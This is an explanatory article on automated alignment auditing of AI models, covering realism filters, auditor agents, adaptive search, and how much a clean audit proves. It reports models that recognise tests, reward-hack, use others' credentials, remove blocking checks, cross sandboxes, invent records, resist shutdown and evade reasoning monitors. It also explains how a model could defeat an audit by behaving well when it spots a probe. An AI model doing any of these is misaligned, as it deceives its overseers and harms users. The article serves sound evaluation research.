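To measure the effect, Anthropic audited ten models with two different auditors, and three judges looked for statements by the tested model that it was in a test. For Claude models, the rate of such statements fell by a median of 37.2 per cent with the filter alone, 21.7 per cent with the new instructions alone and 47.3 per cent with both. These are relative changes, so a rate of 20 per cent would fall to about 10.5 per cent with both. Anthropic expected unstated recognition of tests to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

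Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took less drastic action on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggest that some had missed the better-hidden opportunities. If a model doesn't notice an exposed password, for example, the test can't show whether it would have left the password alone.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 an audit and a real programming session and asked which was the test. This measure doesn't depend on what the tested model says about tests. Sonnet 4.5 mistook the audit for the real session in 4.6 per cent of pairs, and in 32.8 per cent when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from. By the formula for AUC, the lower bound on the total variation distance between audits and real sessions fell from 0.70 to 0.19.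 The tested model, also Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often whether or not the auditor had these resources.

Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never mistook the audit for real use. A more detailed seed instruction raised the rate of such mistakes to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3 per cent.

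Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results will seem neutral. An add-on called Dish runs the tested model inside real agent software such as Claude Code. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the model sees the software's real instructions and tools, but the auditor still makes up most of the tools' results. Dish also lets the auditor replace details that would contradict the scenario, such as the name of the folder the software runs in. In programming audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, GPT-5.5 judged the audit more realistic than a real transcript 3 per cent of the time with Dish, and 9 per cent of the time when the auditor also revised its messages in response to criticism.

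Meridian Labs' version 3 documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists the realism filter as off by default, so two researchers who both report using Petri may have run quite different tests.

### Other auditing agents

OpenAI described its own auditor agents in December 2026. They have a large computing budget and can change the task or its environment after each response from the tested model. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI doesn't say how often the models did these things.

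Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains models specifically to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour, such as a harmful answer. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) first train an investigator model to infer a likely prompt from a response. They then use reinforcement learning to reward it for prompts that make the tested model more likely to produce the chosen behaviour. Unlike Petri's auditor, which adapts during a conversation, this investigator does much of its adapting in training and can then propose prompts quickly.

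### Ten questions instead of 1,023

A simple search shows how many fewer questions a tester needs when it can adapt them. Suppose a tester can put a model under 1,024 levels of pressure, from a mild hint to an open threat. The model behaves badly at every level from some threshold upwards and behaves well at every lower level. The tester wants to find the threshold.

The tester starts at level 512. If the model misbehaves, the threshold is between 1 and 512, and otherwise it is between 513 and 1,024. Each later question halves the remaining range. Since 2^10 = 1,024, ten questions find the exact level.

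A tester who must choose all the questions in advance needs 1,023 of them. Only a question at level 1 can distinguish a threshold of 1 from a threshold of 2, only one at level 2 can distinguish 2 from 3, and so on up to level 1,023.

The advantage is smaller if a rough answer will do. Ten evenly spaced questions, fixed in advance, narrow the threshold to a range of about 93 levels. A tester can also get most of the reduction in questions by adapting only once. A first round of 31 evenly spaced questions leaves 32 possible levels, and a second round of 31 finds the right one, for a total of 62.

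### When the search goes wrong

The method assumes there is only one threshold. Suppose the model misbehaves from level 300 to 400 and again from level 900, but behaves well in between. It passes at level 512, so the tester searches only the upper half, reports a threshold of 900 and misses the lower range. Testing a fixed list of every fiftieth level would have found that range.

The method also assumes consistent answers. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, all ten are right only 60 per cent of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority raises this to about 99 per cent but requires 50 questions. A real model's behaviour may change gradually, though, so that it misbehaves about half the time near the threshold. Repetition then helps much less, and the tester has to accept a range instead of an exact level.

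Finally, the model's answers must not depend on its guess about the search. Suppose the real threshold is 200, but the model recognises the first question as the start of a search and behaves well at level 512. Every later question is above 512, so the model misbehaves at each one just by acting as usual. The tester concludes that the threshold is 513 and, because of one misleading answer, misses more than 300 levels at which the model misbehaves.

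The full fixed list would expose this, because the model would misbehave at levels 511 and 513 but not at 512. An efficient search lacks this redundancy, because each answer rules out levels that the tester then never tests. The tester can restore some redundancy by going back and testing ten random levels between 1 and 512. A model with a threshold of 200 would behave well at all ten only about once in 13,000 attempts, unless it also recognised these checks.

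### What follow-up questions reveal

In a single conversation, each question also gives the model information about the tester. The first nine questions of the search reveal which two levels the tester is choosing between. Rolling back or starting a new session removes this history, but the next question may itself reveal something about the tester.

Anthropic encountered this problem in a whistleblowing study that used Petri to test whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative. The auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", and the test then measured whether the model took a hint. Anthropic also found that telling the auditor which behaviour to look for could improve its questions, but sometimes made it push the model unrealistically towards that behaviour.

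How a behaviour is described to the auditor can affect the results more than what the auditor learns about the tested model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri with two auditors and two tested models, running about 20 audits per combination. One behaviour they studied was reward hacking, meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible programming tasks. They gave the auditor transcripts of the tested model attempting a related benchmark, expecting it to learn that model's weaknesses. Reward hacking scores rose for all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. But the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that increase, and with differently worded instructions, the transcripts had no clear effect.

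The choice of auditor also affected the scores. Without extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5 both averaged 1.7 for reward hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, but 3.9 and 4.8 when Grok 4.5 was. When Slater and colleagues gave the Grok auditor a real codebase to work from, the scores fell to 1.8 and 1.3. They suggest that the codebase may have limited the auditor's choice of scenarios, or that greater realism may have made the tested models less inclined to cheat. They advise researchers to try several auditors before relying on one.

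A model from the same family as the auditor may share the habits that make the auditor's questions predictable, and some of these habits are easy to notice. Anthropic found that Petri's simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. A model from any family could learn to recognise this style.

Little direct evidence shows how much a model benefits from being in the same family as its auditor. In the one case where Slater and colleagues had a model audit itself, Grok 4.5's average reward hacking score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1 depending on the material the auditor received. This result doesn't show whether Grok predicted its own questions. To measure any family advantage, researchers would have to compare similarly skilled auditors from the model's own family and from other families.

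Searching also leaves less computing power for realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their method of revising messages with giving the auditor more turns, using a similar amount of computing power. The extra turns produced eight or nine branches in a typical audit, and the worst of these contained more concerning behaviour than the revised audits did. But even the most realistic branch was less convincing than the revised audits. More turns are therefore the better use of computing power unless the tested model is adjusting to the test, in which case more realism is better.

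### A failure is not a rate

A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time in every scenario. An auditor that tries 200 scenarios once each has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The scenario that produced the failure will look like a trigger for misbehaviour, but the model will misbehave in only about 1 per cent of reruns.

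In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute warn of a subtler version of this mistake. They typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. Suppose a scenario includes a threat to replace the model, and a tester adjusts the scenario until the model misbehaves. The tester then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. Almost any change would probably have reduced the rate, because the tester chose all the other details for producing misbehaviour in combination with the threat, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model was protecting itself.

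To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues judged each change to a scenario by its effect across random combinations of 12 features, such as threats, instructions and the date, and across randomly chosen models. They then collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 environments. Features that would matter to a model pursuing its own aims, such as a threat of replacement, explained about as much of the misbehaviour as features that wouldn't.

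A search for failures can sometimes give a lower bound on how often a model misbehaves. If the prompts an investigator has found make up one in 10,000 real requests, and the model misbehaves on half of them, it must misbehave on at least one request in 20,000, because undiscovered failures can only increase the rate. However, the tester needs to know how often people write such prompts, and an investigator may find prompts that almost no one would write. Transluce has proposed a bound of this kind, called the propensity bound, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*.

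### How much a clean audit proves

Redwood Research argued in 2026 that current alignment assessments are weak evidence if a model can recognise and evade audits, and proposed measuring those abilities. A calculation shows why they matter so much. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned. A well-behaved model passes the audit 95 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one that doesn't recognise the audit passes 20 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability of misalignment falls to

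(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3 per cent.

Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises and evades the audit 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing is then 92 per cent, and a pass reduces the probability of misalignment only from 10 to 9.7 per cent. The audit and the result are the same in both cases, so the developer can tell which calculation applies only by estimating how well the model can evade the audit.

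Testers can estimate this ability by instructing a model to evade oversight and seeing whether it succeeds. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra and found that it could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. A clean report from those monitors is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior, although the result does not show that Astra evades them without being instructed to. A failed attempt would be more reassuring, but only if the model was really trying, and a misaligned model could fail deliberately.

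Auditing games, like the one on sandbagging, test the auditors instead, and automated auditors have had mixed results in them. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* won 42 per cent of the time in a game where it had to discover a model's hidden goal, although it could also examine the model's internal activity. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. Stronger training against confession made the models harder to audit.

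These games probably give a better idea of what auditors miss than a clean audit of an ordinary model does, because the researchers planted the flaws and know what there was to find. But a flaw that arises in ordinary training may be easier to find than a planted one, or harder if a more capable model hides it better.

OpenAI responds to doubts about any single test by combining fixed tests and audits with controlled experiments and observations from training and internal use. This is a good answer if the methods fail for different reasons. Three methods that each miss a problem 20 per cent of the time will all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but still 20 per cent of the time if they all miss it because the model recognises tests. Observations of real work are therefore especially valuable, although a model may still behave differently when it expects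 monitoring.

### Searching first and measuring afterwards

Models are easier to compare on fixed tests than in adaptive audits, because every model answers the same questions. In an adaptive audit, the questions depend on the model's earlier answers, so one model may score worse than another because the auditor searched more successfully, not because the model is worse. OpenAI therefore checks its auditors' findings and turns some of them into fixed tests, which it uses to compare models and see whether a remedy worked.

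The tester should measure how often a failure occurs on new examples, not on the ones that revealed it. Suppose an auditor finds a model inventing records to replace lost data. The tester describes the general situation, in which an agent loses data that a user needs, and draws 1,000 new scenarios of that kind at random. If the model invents records in 80 of them, it does so in about 8 per cent of such situations, give or take 2 points. If agents lose such data in one real session in 2,000, this failure should occur in about 4 sessions in 100,000, assuming the scenarios resemble real cases and the model behaves the same way in both.

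Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of requests instead of individual prompts. The categories have to be general enough to occur in real use but specific enough to produce the failure reliably. To measure how often a behaviour occurs, Anthropic offers a second tool, Bloom, which generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and reports the share of runs that a judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. Anthropic has used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation.

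If the auditor searches for failures in only one model, the resulting test will tend to make that model look worse than rivals whose weaknesses no one looked for. The tester can reduce this bias by searching all the models equally hard and combining the categories before drawing the random sample. The sample then gives a fair comparison on the failures the search found, but not on those it missed.
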